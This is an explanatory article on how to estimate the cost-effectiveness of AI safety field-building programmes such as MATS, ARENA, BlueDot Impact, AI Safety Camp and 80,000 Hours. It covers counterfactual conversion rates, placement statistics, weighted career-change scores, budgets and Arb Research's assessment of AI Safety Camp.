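# Cost-effectiveness modelling of AI safety field-building programmes

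## What field-building programmes do and what a cost-effectiveness model estimates

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Some people in the field study AI models and look for ways to make them reliable, while others work on the rules that companies and governments apply to them.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI safety, estimates that only a few thousand people work in the field. Field-building programmes try to increase that number, make people in the field better at their jobs, or move them into jobs where they are more useful. BlueDot's courses are free and some fellowships pay their fellows, so donors cover most of the costs and want to know how much useful work each dollar buys. A cost-effectiveness model is an attempt to estimate this.

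### The main kinds of programme

Introductory courses take the least time. BlueDot Impact's courses run online and last 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. They pair two or three hours of reading with a two-hour discussion in expert-led groups of about eight. More than 10,000 people have gone through BlueDot's training since 2022, and the course it recommends taking first is open to people of any background.

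University student groups do similar work on campus, with students teaching other students. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, supports the organisers of these groups through a fellowship called Pathfinder, which gives them money and a mentor. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Most groups admit any interested student, so selection applies mainly to the organisers.

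A bootcamp is short and full-time. ML4Good (2026) scheduled two in France for autumn 2026, each lasting just over a week, and looked for people who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or events with a local student group. ARENA, in London, is longer and much more technical. Participants spend up to five weeks writing code to build neural networks, examine what happens inside them, train them by reward and design tests of what they can do. For the round from 25 May to 26 June 2026, ARENA (2026) reports that 27 of 571 applicants started and 26 finished.

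People who are working or studying can take a part-time project course instead. AI Safety Camp (2025) recruited for an eleventh edition, which ran online from January to April 2026 and had small teams work on projects the organisers had already picked. The camp expects ten hours a week from each member. Applicants can apply to a particular project, and the camp had no money for general stipends when it invited project leads. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* records 159 participants and two staff for the 2024 edition, and AI Safety Camp asked donors for $126,000 to cover the twelfth edition's basic operations. Kairos runs SPAR, a larger part-time remote programme, which received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people.

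Research fellowships are among the more expensive field-building programmes. MATS, the best known, places each fellow with an established researcher to work on a project full-time. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and MATS (2026) made about 120 offers, to work with about 100 mentors. For the ten-week autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month of computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing alone come to roughly $30,000 per fellow, so covering them for about four fellows costs as much as AI Safety Camp needs to run a whole edition. Cost-effectiveness models are meant to answer questions such as whether four MATS fellows or one AI Safety Camp does more for the field.

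Low acceptance rates are a poor guide to the quality of a programme's participants. Kairos reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months and that many of the new ones are weaker, so a programme's acceptance rate can fall without its participants getting any better. People also move from one programme to another. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety work or another fellowship. One person who takes a BlueDot course and then goes to ML4Good, ARENA and MATS will be counted in four sets of alumni statistics.

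### Money and numbers in 2026

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals combine training with research, and much of the 2026 total is for research, including the largest single AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment laboratory called Resolution. Only scattered figures are available for field-building alone. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, a page for would-be founders, lists $71 million raised, though BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

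The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists the main funders and what each will probably give this year. The estimates add up to about $1.85 billion, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, followed by the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy ($200 million) and two smaller foundations, Macroscopic and Astralis ($100 million each). The money also comes from fewer sources than the list suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate entry, recommended in its main round this year. A few grantmakers therefore decide most of what gets built, so a model that changed some of their minds could move a lot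 of money. Coefficient Giving also reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact, which gives grants that are quick to assess an advantage that a per-dollar estimate doesn't capture.

Research fellowships were on track to produce roughly 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, in a field of a few thousand people. If both figures are roughly right, the fellowships produce nearly as many people in one year as already work in the field, and a model that credits every graduate with a new career in AI safety will be badly wrong.

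### The formula

Almost every model in this area is a version of one fraction:

cost-effectiveness = (expected outcome with the programme − expected outcome without it) ÷ cost

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that has run several field-building programmes, uses cost-effectiveness models that measure the outcome in years of research and the cost in millions of dollars.

The second term in the brackets is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the programme had never run. For example, ARENA's last report describes six participants who had full-time AI safety jobs about to start when the bootcamp ended, but all six had secured those jobs before the first day. The jobs appear on both sides of the minus sign and cancel out. The bootcamp may still have made these participants better at the work, but that is a different outcome and needs its own estimate. Most cases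 are less clear, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the bootcamp. The nearest substitute is a comparison with applicants who just missed a place, and an audit of 17 programmes this year found none that had published one.

Suppose a bootcamp with 20 participants costs $200,000. Six of them go on to work in AI safety, but two of those would have done so anyway. The placement rate, the share of participants who enter the field for any reason, is 30%. The conversion rate, the share who enter because of the bootcamp, is 20%, or four people. The cost per conversion is therefore $50,000. Counting all six would reduce the estimate to about $33,000 per person.

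That $50,000 is an average over the whole bootcamp. Suppose the organisers consider adding five places. They have already paid for the hall and the teachers, so the extra places cost only $30,000, but the next five applicants are less promising, and the organisers expect half an additional researcher from all five combined. The marginal cost, which is the cost per unit of added benefit, is therefore $60,000 per researcher. A donor deciding whether the bootcamp should exist needs the average cost, while a donor asked to fund the expansion needs the marginal cost. The marginal cost can be much higher or lower than the average.

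"Half a researcher" is an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. It could mean a 50% chance of one extra researcher or a 10% chance of five, and the formula gives both the same value.

The example passes quickly over several things that a modeller has to settle:

1. The outcome is whatever the modeller chooses to count. Here it is people working in AI safety, but one could count attendance or published papers, and the ranking of programmes might change.
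2. The cost ought to take in everything the programme uses, including staff, overheads, stipends and computing.
3. The conversion rate turns a number of participants into a number of new people in the field.
4. The counterfactual is the part of the conversion rate that the organisers cannot see, the two people who would have come anyway.
5. Displacement happens when a newcomer takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. If one of the four did that, the field has grown by three.
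6. A year of research is worth more from some people, and on some topics, than from others, so a modeller needs weights.
7. Time matters because research done in 2032 may be worth less than the same research done in 2027, or more.
8. Uncertainty attaches to every one of these numbers, and the errors multiply.

Written out, with N for participants, p₁ for the placement rate, p₀ for the share who would have entered the field regardless, d for the share of newcomers who displace someone, V for the value today of one newcomer's research and C for the cost, the fraction becomes:

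cost-effectiveness = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d) × V ÷ C

For the invented bootcamp this is 20 × (0.30 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.25) × V, or three newcomers' worth of research. If each newcomer is worth three research years in today's terms, the bootcamp yields nine research years for $200,000, or 45 per million dollars. The organisers guessed that two of the six participants placed would have entered the field anyway, but nobody observed this number. If it was four, the estimate halves to 22.5 research years per million dollars, even though the placements, budget and participants are unchanged.

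### Why this is harder than modelling a health programme

Health charities estimate the same fraction with better information. To measure the effect of insecticide-treated bed nets, researchers gave them out in some places chosen at random, left other places without, and counted child deaths in both. The places without nets serve as the counterfactual, and child deaths are very nearly the outcome the charity cares about.

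AI safety field-building programmes ultimately aim to lower the chance of catastrophe from AI, which nobody can measure before or after a programme. If no catastrophe happens, it will be impossible to tell whether a bootcamp in London contributed. Any benefit also depends on a series of later steps involving other people. A graduate finds a mentor, joins a team and perhaps publishes a method some years later, and then an AI company has to adopt it. Kairos believes the first of these steps are getting faster. It used to estimate that its strongest participants took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. This is its own estimate for the people it considers most promising, and it is based on how quickly they are moving into the work, so it does not imply that the later steps are getting faster.

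Some effects are hard to assign to any single programme. A bootcamp may be worth running mainly because its graduates can move on to a fellowship, and dividing the credit between the two is then partly a matter of convention. The Center for AI Safety says its models leave out interactions between programmes.

The Center for AI Safety considered a more ambitious measure, basis points of existential risk, meaning hundredths of a percentage point off the probability of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its future. This unit would make very different programmes comparable, but it would need strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. The Center chose years of research instead, because a modeller can at least gather evidence on how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study. This measure gives no credit to work by politicians or lobbyists. That omission matters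 more now that MATS has tracks in policy and in founding new organisations, and Kairos has argued since April that the field's greatest shortage is of generalists who can run things, rather than researchers.

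## What counts as an outcome: attendance, placements, publications and new researchers

A modeller can count a programme's results at any point from a participant's enrolment to the time, if it comes, when their work makes AI safer. Early counts are reliable and cheap to collect, but donors care about them only indirectly. Later counts are closer to the goal, but they take years to collect and depend on more guesses. Programmes also know which measures funders look at, and they can raise nearly any measure without doing more good.

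### Attendance and satisfaction

Any programme can count its participants and ask them how useful it was. 80,000 Hours (2025), a UK nonprofit that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI, reports both figures. Its advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, and people rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. The yearly average has stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020, although the number of calls rose from 284 to about 1,500 before falling back. Because the score hardly changes, it is little help in deciding which year's calls did more good. Someone can also enjoy a call and then do nothing about it.

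Counts of people reached can mislead funders even more, because they don't show whether a programme is attracting promising people at a reasonable cost. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024, and on average the advertising met or beat expectations. An internal analysis then concluded that the adverts were not attracting the most promising people cheaply enough, and 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

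A programme can raise attendance by advertising more or admitting nearly everyone, and raise satisfaction by admitting people who already agree with it. The problem is worse for video channels, whose operators can count minutes watched but rarely know who was watching.

### Placements

The placement rate is closer to a programme's goal than attendance is. To measure it, a programme surveys its alumni or looks them up, often on LinkedIn. It then has to decide which jobs count, how long after the programme to look, and how to treat alumni it cannot find. Programmes can make these choices differently, so the same published percentage can mean different things.

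For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 alumni profiles from nine research, policy and journalism fellowships. The table below shows Clay's count alongside figures from four programmes.

| Programme or dataset | Placement rate | What counts | Who is in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | Work in AI safety or security | Alumni, number not given |
| Talos | 70% (58 of 83) | Placement after the fellowship | 83 alumni |
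| BlueDot Impact | 25% | "Impactful roles" within six months | Graduates, number not given |
| Clay | About 80% | Work in AI safety, judged by eye | Fellowship alumni on LinkedIn |
| MATS survey | 83% to 100%, by cohort | Work at an AI safety organisation | 106 alumni who chose to answer |

LASR Labs, a research programme, gives its figure in recruitment posts, and Talos, a policy fellowship, gives its figure in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a report supporting its figure, though Talos does provide the count. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so one person changes a cohort's rate by six to eight percentage points.

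BlueDot publishes no definition of an impactful role. If the 25% figure applied to all of the more than 10,000 people it has trained, over 2,500 would have found such roles, close to the size of the whole AI safety field. Even if some of those roles are in biosecurity, either the definition must be broad or the figure must cover only some of the people who took a course.

Clay applied one rough standard to nine fellowships, which none of the programmes' own figures do. He calls the resulting 80% directional. He worked it out quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and he told a commenter that he had no formal definition. His data also cover only alumni who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it.

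His data on what alumni did next are firmer. Of the 647 alumni, 72 (11.1%) took another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and 6.9% for MATS. A modeller has to decide whether to count a second fellowship as a placement. If it counts, a programme can raise its placement rate just by helping alumni into another programme. Clay also estimated that about 30 alumni (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Some donors would count those jobs as a harm, because they may help make AI more powerful.

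The simplest way for a programme to raise its placement rate is to admit people who already have a job lined up, as six participants in ARENA's last round did.

The highest rates in the table come from a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The analysis has no named author or publisher and is hosted at a generic address rather than on MATS's website, though its recommendations are for the people designing MATS's autumn 2026 selection round. Of the 123 alumni who answered, 106 are included in the results by cohort. Each cohort has between 4 and 20 respondents, and the 100% rate for cohort 5.1 is based on four people. Alumni chose whether to take part, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful people are heavily over-represented.

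The data also show signs of errors. The written summary gives the share working at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", but every cohort in the table is at 83% or above. The table also lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or one of the figures is wrong.

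The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The written summary instead describes connections and CVs as dominant and skill as mentioned less often, which is true only if CVs, connections and references are counted together (75 mentions to 32). Modellers need to know which reading is right. If MATS mainly teaches people to do research, its fellows will do better work wherever they go, but if it mainly supplies credentials, part of its effect may be to change which applicant an employer picks.

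Low response rates greatly widen the range of possible outcomes. An earlier MATS survey had a 46% response rate. If 80% of respondents to such a survey worked in AI safety, the rate among all alumni could be anywhere from 37%, if no non-respondents did, to 91%, if all of them did. Only two of the 17 programmes in this year's audit publish the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

### Publications and new organisations

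Papers and citations are attractive measures for programmes that train researchers because anyone can check them without a survey. But papers take time to produce. In the MATS survey, 70% of respondents from cohort 4.0 had published something since the programme, compared with 33% of those from the much more recent cohort 8.1. A modeller who ignored how long each cohort had had to publish would conclude that MATS was getting worse. The samples are also tiny, and the 75% of cohort 5.1 respondents who had a paper at a top conference were three people.

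Publication counts leave out safety work that companies keep to themselves and most advice to governments. They also give a minor paper the same weight as a major one. Citations only partly correct this, because a paper on a fashionable topic is cited more than an equally good paper on a neglected one. A programme can raise its count by steering fellows towards projects that will yield a paper in ten weeks, splitting one result into two papers, or adding fellows to papers that their mentors would have written anyway.

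Founding an organisation can matter more than a cohort of placements, because the organisation goes on to hire other people. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, credits MATS with Apollo's existence. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research group, says something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both are founders' own guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

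The number of organisations a programme's alumni start doesn't show whether those organisations survive or do anything useful, and a new organisation may draw its staff and grants from existing ones. Registering a company is also easy. If funders judge a programme by this number, its staff have a reason to encourage people to become founders even when they would do better as employees.

### Career changes and new researchers

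Estimates of counterfactual new researchers, N × (p₁ − p₀) in the formula, usually rely on what participants believe they would have done without the programme. 80,000 Hours has been trying to measure something similar for more than a decade, though it counts career changes towards any of the problems it considers most important. It has revised the measure several times and published its reasons.

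The first unit was the "significant plan change". 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined this as a 20% shift in someone's plans that 80,000 Hours had plausibly caused, and staff had found 107 cases by December 2013. A 20% shift in confidence was hard to measure, and the definition strictly included anyone who went from 80% to 100% sure of a career they had already chosen. In 2015, 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* switched to self-reports, counting a change if someone said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact.

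The new definition was easier to apply, but a student who changed degree course counted as much as someone who took a job at a highly effective charity. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* explains that in October 2015 staff began to score each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much extra impact they expected from it. The number of new plan changes rose from 74 in 2014 to 353 in 2015, an increase of 377%, while the weighted total rose by only 120%.

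Staff at 80,000 Hours later added scores of 100 and 1,000, and dropped the score of 0.1 in 2018. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours listed typical cases and revised weights that staff thought were more accurate. Several of the cases refer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

| Rating | Typical case in 2018 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
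| 1 | Pledging a share of income to effective charities, or a 10% chance of a rated-10 change | 0.7 |
| 10 | A junior job at an effective altruism nonprofit, or starting graduate school with AI safety in mind | 10 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or a specialist institute | 150 |
| 1,000 | Like a rated-100 change, with roughly ten times the impact | 2,000 |

Each rating combined the size of the improvement with the chance that the career change would have happened anyway. For the most valuable cases, staff interviewed the person and typically asked donors and relevant organisations to estimate the gain. With the revised weights, 21 changes rated 100 or 1,000, out of more than 2,000 recorded, account for about 70% of all points. A donor could therefore learn very little about the total points from a simple count of career changes.

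The same concentration makes the yearly totals erratic. 80,000 Hours recorded 23% fewer points in 2018 than in 2017, mainly because 2017 included the only change it had ever rated 1,000. It calculated that the total would have grown by 28% without that person. Changes in how staff worked also affected the total. After staff removed several prominent survey requests from the website, responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and they recorded 145 fewer rated-1 changes. They also became stricter about what earned a 10, which they estimated had lowered the number of those changes by about 20%.

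A more serious problem was that some ratings overstated 80,000 Hours' role. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the most valuable changes for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as much smaller than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two. When staff reviewed their own cases, five changes that they had rated 100 or more no longer met the standard.

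The score had also caused problems as a target. For 2017, 80,000 Hours aimed to triple the weighted total while also concentrating on rated-10 changes. But a rated-10 change takes one to three years to appear, and its planned projects were better suited to producing rated-1 changes. It dropped the target halfway through the year. It also concluded that it had put significant effort into a score that many donors did not find useful.

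In 2019, 80,000 Hours staff built two systems to replace their earlier measure of plan changes. The "criteria-based" system is a quick check. In the 2022 user survey, a change qualified if someone had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. Of the 1,021 respondents who credited 80,000 Hours with increasing their impact, 266 met these criteria. For the "top plan change" system, staff investigate in depth the few cases that account for most of the value. The *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 criteria-based changes for 2020 and a net 11 top plan changes, after adding 12 new ones and removing an older one that no longer qualified.

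The in-depth case studies take hundreds of hours and lag the work by years, and raters often disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. The review for 2023 to mid-2025 relies more on figures that are easier to collect. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times what it has tracked. Its staff also ran 491 candidate searches for employers, and they know of 24 placements that those searches influenced.

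Other career organisations have run into the same problems. Impact Academy modelled its score on 80,000 Hours' weighted one, because a yes-or-no count ignored how unevenly impact is spread between people. In 2021, AAC, which recruits for animal charities, replaced its plain count of career changes. Its new unit is the value of bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average role at a high-impact charity. HIP recently removed some career transitions from its totals because they had never happened.

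A programme can raise a weighted count by rating outcomes generously, by recording intentions before anyone has changed jobs, or by looking harder for successes. Even honest ratings don't settle how programmes should share credit. Suppose someone needed both a bootcamp and a fellowship to enter the field. Each programme can claim one new researcher, so a donor who adds up their reports will count two. If either programme would have been enough alone, neither was necessary and the total is zero. 80,000 Hours described both cases in its 2018 notes and said it had not found a better rule.

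### Research years and reduction in risk

If a model counts new researchers, one who leaves the field after a year counts as much as one who stays for 20. Counting years of research instead avoids this, but the modeller must then estimate how long each newcomer will stay and how much research they will do. The Center for AI Safety's unit, the quality-adjusted research year, also weights each year by ability, topic and timing. Few participants have been in the field long enough to show how long they will stay, so career length is largely an assumption, and changing it from five years to ten doubles the result.

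To estimate risk reduction from research years, a model needs a conversion rate. The hypothetical bootcamp in the previous section yielded 45 research years per million dollars. If 1,000 extra research years lower the probability of catastrophe by one basis point, spending a million dollars on the bootcamp lowers it by 0.045 of a basis point. If it takes 100,000 research years, the same spending lowers it by 0.00045 of a basis point. Nobody has evidence showing which rate is closer to the truth.

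The exchange rate also doesn't help a donor choose between two programmes that both produce research, because it multiplies both results by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. If research on one topic reduces risk more than research on another, a modeller can weight the topics accordingly without quantifying risk.

A donor who wants to compare a bootcamp with lobbying for regulation needs a common unit such as risk, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the assumed conversion rate. When 80,000 Hours set up its ratings, it tried a similar conversion into money, aiming for a change rated 100 to be worth very roughly $1 million to $10 million in donations to a fund for long-term causes. It found that people in its own community held "hugely different views" about what extra funding was worth, and planned to replace the estimate. Agreeing on a rate for risk would be harder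 still. Some people doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, and others think that training more people in machine learning mainly supplies AI companies with staff, so they would set the rate at zero or below.

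## From budget to new researchers: the cost of a career change

The simplest cost-effectiveness model counts new researchers and leaves out what their work is worth:

cost per new researcher = budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

This is the earlier formula turned upside down, with every newcomer worth the same and nobody displaced, so a lower number is better.

When the conversion rate is uncertain, the estimated cost per researcher depends on how organisers average. Suppose a course costs $100,000 for 100 people, and the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, which would mean two or ten new researchers. The expected number is six, at about $16,700 each. Averaging the two possible costs per researcher, $50,000 and $10,000, gives $30,000 instead. The $16,700 is the better figure for a donor who pays for many such courses, because it is roughly what each researcher will cost across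 all of them.

The budget and the number of participants are also uncertain until a programme has run. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the Center for AI Safety's model of its student programmes, treats both as unknown even for programmes that have already finished. The conversion rate is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, but the budget is also harder to estimate than it looks.

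### What belongs in the budget

In an interview with Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, then at ML4Good, put the average budget of its bootcamps at about €30,000 for some 20 participants. Teachers, teaching assistants and a cook cost the most, followed by the venue. Two experienced assistants can handle 20 people, so one more participant may add only the cost of a bed and some meals, but a group of 30 needs a larger venue and more assistants. The cheapest bootcamp cost €22,000 for 20 people. Another, planned for 30, cost about €40,000, but only 26 people came, which raised the cost per participant from about €1,330 to about €1,540.

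Other costs don't depend on how many bootcamps ML4Good runs. It had two full-time staff at the time of the interview and planned 12 bootcamps that year. It also took around 40% of its new governance curriculum from the technical one. Oliveira thought each bootcamp had probably cost more when ML4Good organised them one at a time.

She didn't say whether the €30,000 includes the two permanent employees. If it doesn't, and each of them costs €60,000 a year (an invented figure), they add €10,000, or a third, to the average cost of a bootcamp. As a rough check, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) to ML4Good over two years. If this pays for 12 bootcamps a year and ML4Good has no other income, each one costs about $40,000. The €30,000 average is roughly $35,000, so the true cost is probably a little higher.

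Most of the money in a research fellowship may go to the fellows and their experiments. At the rates MATS offered for autumn 2026, ten weeks of computing costs about $18,500 per fellow and the stipend about $11,500. A modeller should use what fellows actually spend on computing, since someone working on policy will need very little of it. In MATS's survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 30% said they would have taken part for no stipend. MATS can't easily tell in advance who those people are, so it pays everyone. If the same share holds today, MATS spends about $16,400 on stipends for each fellow who needs one.

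Participants also give up time, which does not appear in any programme's accounts. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has written that many of its fellows left highly paid industry jobs, or could have had them, and accepted $30 to $50 an hour. An engineer on $200,000 a year gives up about $38,500 in ten weeks and receives about $11,500 from MATS, and so loses about $27,000. To capture the whole cost, a modeller should count either the salary given up or the stipend plus the shortfall, because adding the full salary to the stipend would count $11,500 twice.

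Whether a donor should care about the $27,000 depends on what the engineer would otherwise have been doing. An engineer who leaves a job in online advertising takes no work away from AI safety. If the engineer was already doing safety research, the field loses ten weeks of it, and the fellowship has a net benefit only if it more than makes up for that loss.

Programmes that pay no stipend also take up participants' time. AI Safety Camp's ten hours a week add up to about 150 hours per person. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $4,500, more than five times what the camp spends on each participant. ML4Good's participants give up eight days, plus the 10 to 20 hours of preparation they agree to when they apply. It has also asked them to pay for their own travel unless the cost would stop them from coming, and it caps its help at €180 per person.

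Mentors' time may be the largest hidden cost of fellowships. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, who have work of their own to do. If a mentor spends 50 hours on each fellow and earns $100 an hour, the time is worth $5,000, but this probably understates the loss. Kidd thinks a shortage of mentors limits the number of new researchers more than a shortage of money does, in which case an extra $5,000 wouldn't buy another 50 hours of good mentoring. But Kidd also says that fellows boost their mentors' research, and some mentors credit MATS with teaching them to lead projects. If fellows save their mentors more time than they take up, the net cost of mentoring is negative.

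AI Safety Camp gets round the shortage by setting a much lower bar for its project leads. One of its organisers says this is why the camp can grow so easily, and accepts that some leads are learning as they go. The AI company Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, so outside donors spend nothing on it, but the fellowship still uses the time of researchers who could be working on safety directly.

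Applying also takes up the time of people who are rejected. If each of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort spent five hours on the application, they spent about 11,000 hours in total, more than five years of full-time work. ML4Good receives 130 to 150 applications for a bootcamp and interviews about 40 people for 15 minutes each, which takes its staff about ten hours.

A fully loaded cost covers all the money a programme uses, but not unpaid time. Only one of the 17 programmes in this year's audit has published even this incomplete cost per outcome.

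### Cost per participant

The figures below cover different things, so they are only a rough guide to which programmes are cheap.

| Programme | Cost per participant | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course | About £440 | BlueDot's own estimate |
| AI Safety Camp, twelfth edition | About $800 | Basic operations, if 159 people take part as in 2024 |
| ML4Good | About €1,500 (€1,100 at the cheapest) | Staff, venue and food for eight days |
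| MATS, autumn 2026 | At least $30,000 | Stipend and computing only, for ten weeks |

The $30,000 for MATS leaves out housing, travel and staff. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers has guessed that MATS costs $50,000 per person, including stipends. Using the $30,000 figure, MATS costs nearly 40 times as much per person as AI Safety Camp, partly because its fellows work more hours. A MATS fellow works about 400 hours in ten weeks, so the programme costs about $75 per hour of work. AI Safety Camp costs about $5 per hour, making MATS 14 times as expensive on that measure.

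A low cost per participant is hard to interpret without an estimate of the conversion rate, and the definition of a conversion can matter more than the cost. For *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot Impact staff looked up the 342 people accepted onto that year's course and estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when it started and 123 were at the time of the analysis. At £440 per person, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who had moved into the field.

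But 85 of those 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot argues the course helped these 85 find useful roles sooner. It believes most of the other 20, who had planned a different career or made no plans, would not be in the field without the course. If only those 20 count, each new researcher cost about £7,500, five times as much as if all 105 count. Both figures come from BlueDot's own reading of its alumni's applications, careers and survey answers.

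The simple model also makes MATS look less cost-effective than a cheaper programme. Even if MATS converted every fellow, it would spend at least $30,000 per new researcher. AI Safety Camp would spend about $10,000 if it converts 8% of its participants, the rate that the only outside assessment of the camp found most reasonable. Kidd responds that MATS mainly speeds up people who would probably have entered the field anyway but taken much longer to become competent. A model that counts only new researchers leaves this out. To include it, a modeller would have to estimate how many months MATS saves each fellow.

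### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

The outside assessment is the most detailed public attempt to apply the simple model to a real programme. Holton and Yagudin wrote it, and the research consultancy Arb Research published it on 23 January 2024. They wanted to know how many people had become AI safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp.

The camp's organisers commissioned the work from Arb for $10,000. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the two directors and two of the camp's organisers could comment on the report before it was published. All of this is in the published assessment or the discussion beneath it.

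Holton and Yagudin count new researchers because of a simple model of a research field, in which output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. They argue that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and that a short part-time camp is unlikely to change the other three factors for long. The second argument is a good reason for their choice. The first is weaker because the model multiplies the four factors, so making every researcher 10% more productive raises output as much as adding 10% more researchers, unless productivity is already close to its maximum.

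Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated a pessimistic rate of 1.6% (4 of 249), which assumes that the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply.

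One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was Leech, an Arb director whom the assessment describes as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Leech accounts for a quarter or a fifth of the pivotal cases in the survey, because the assessment gives the number of such cases as four in one place and five in another.

The tracking study matters more because it doesn't depend on who chose to reply. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and were long enough ago for careers to have developed. They found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing after it, not counting the camp project and anything that grew from it. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, they judged that 8 of the 101 (7.9%) had plausibly changed direction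 after the camp. Their typical example is Fabien Roger, who went on to the research organisation Redwood Research.

Holton estimated a conversion rate of 5% to 10%, with a 70% chance that the true rate falls in that range. The range may be too narrow even if all eight judgements are correct, because a standard 95% confidence interval for 8 cases in 101 people runs from about 4% to 15%.

A publication is also an imperfect sign of a career change. The method misses people who do safety work without publishing it, and includes anyone who wrote one paper and then left. Holton and Yagudin point out that a change of direction after the camp doesn't show that the camp caused it, because the camp attracts people who are already interested. On the other hand, their estimate may understate the camp's value because they gave it no credit for benefits they couldn't measure, including help to people who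 were already researchers. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, but found several clear cases.

The assessment used the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed about 100 participants. This gave four estimates, from $6,000 per new researcher with the smaller budget and a 10% rate to $60,000 with the larger budget and a 5% rate. Its summary gives only the two middle estimates, "roughly $12–30K per researcher". The table below adds the other rates the assessment reports.

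| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost with a $60,000 budget | Cost with a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 first published after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | Top of Holton's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 plausibly changed direction | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 5% | Bottom of Holton's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, if no non-respondent changed career | $37,500 | $187,500 |

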